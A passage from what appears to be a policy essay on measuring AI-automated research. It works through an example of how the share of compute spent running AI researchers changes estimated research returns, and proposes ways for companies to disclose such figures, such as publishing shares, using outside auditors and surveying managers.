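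An example shows how much one share can matter. Suppose staff and experimental compute each triple in a year while the compute used to run AI researchers grows 100-fold. If running AI takes 1% of research spending, total effort grows 3.1-fold. If it takes 20%, effort grows sixfold. With algorithmic efficiency tripling in both cases, the estimated return to research is 0.97 in the first and 0.61 in the second. (Both estimates assume steady growth, which such a rapid change would disturb.)

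OpenAI reported the 100-fold rise in internal coding's share of its research compute but not the starting share, which it could easily have included. Without that figure, readers can't tell which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle for the cheapest items. Companies could protect some of their secrets by publishing shares and growth rates instead of totals, or by giving the full figures to an outside auditor. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows that the second option is possible, but also that its value to the public depends on how much the company redacts. The survey of managers would reveal the least about any particular model and could begin immediately. Repeating it every few months would show whether compute was becoming a tighter limit as AI took over more of the research.
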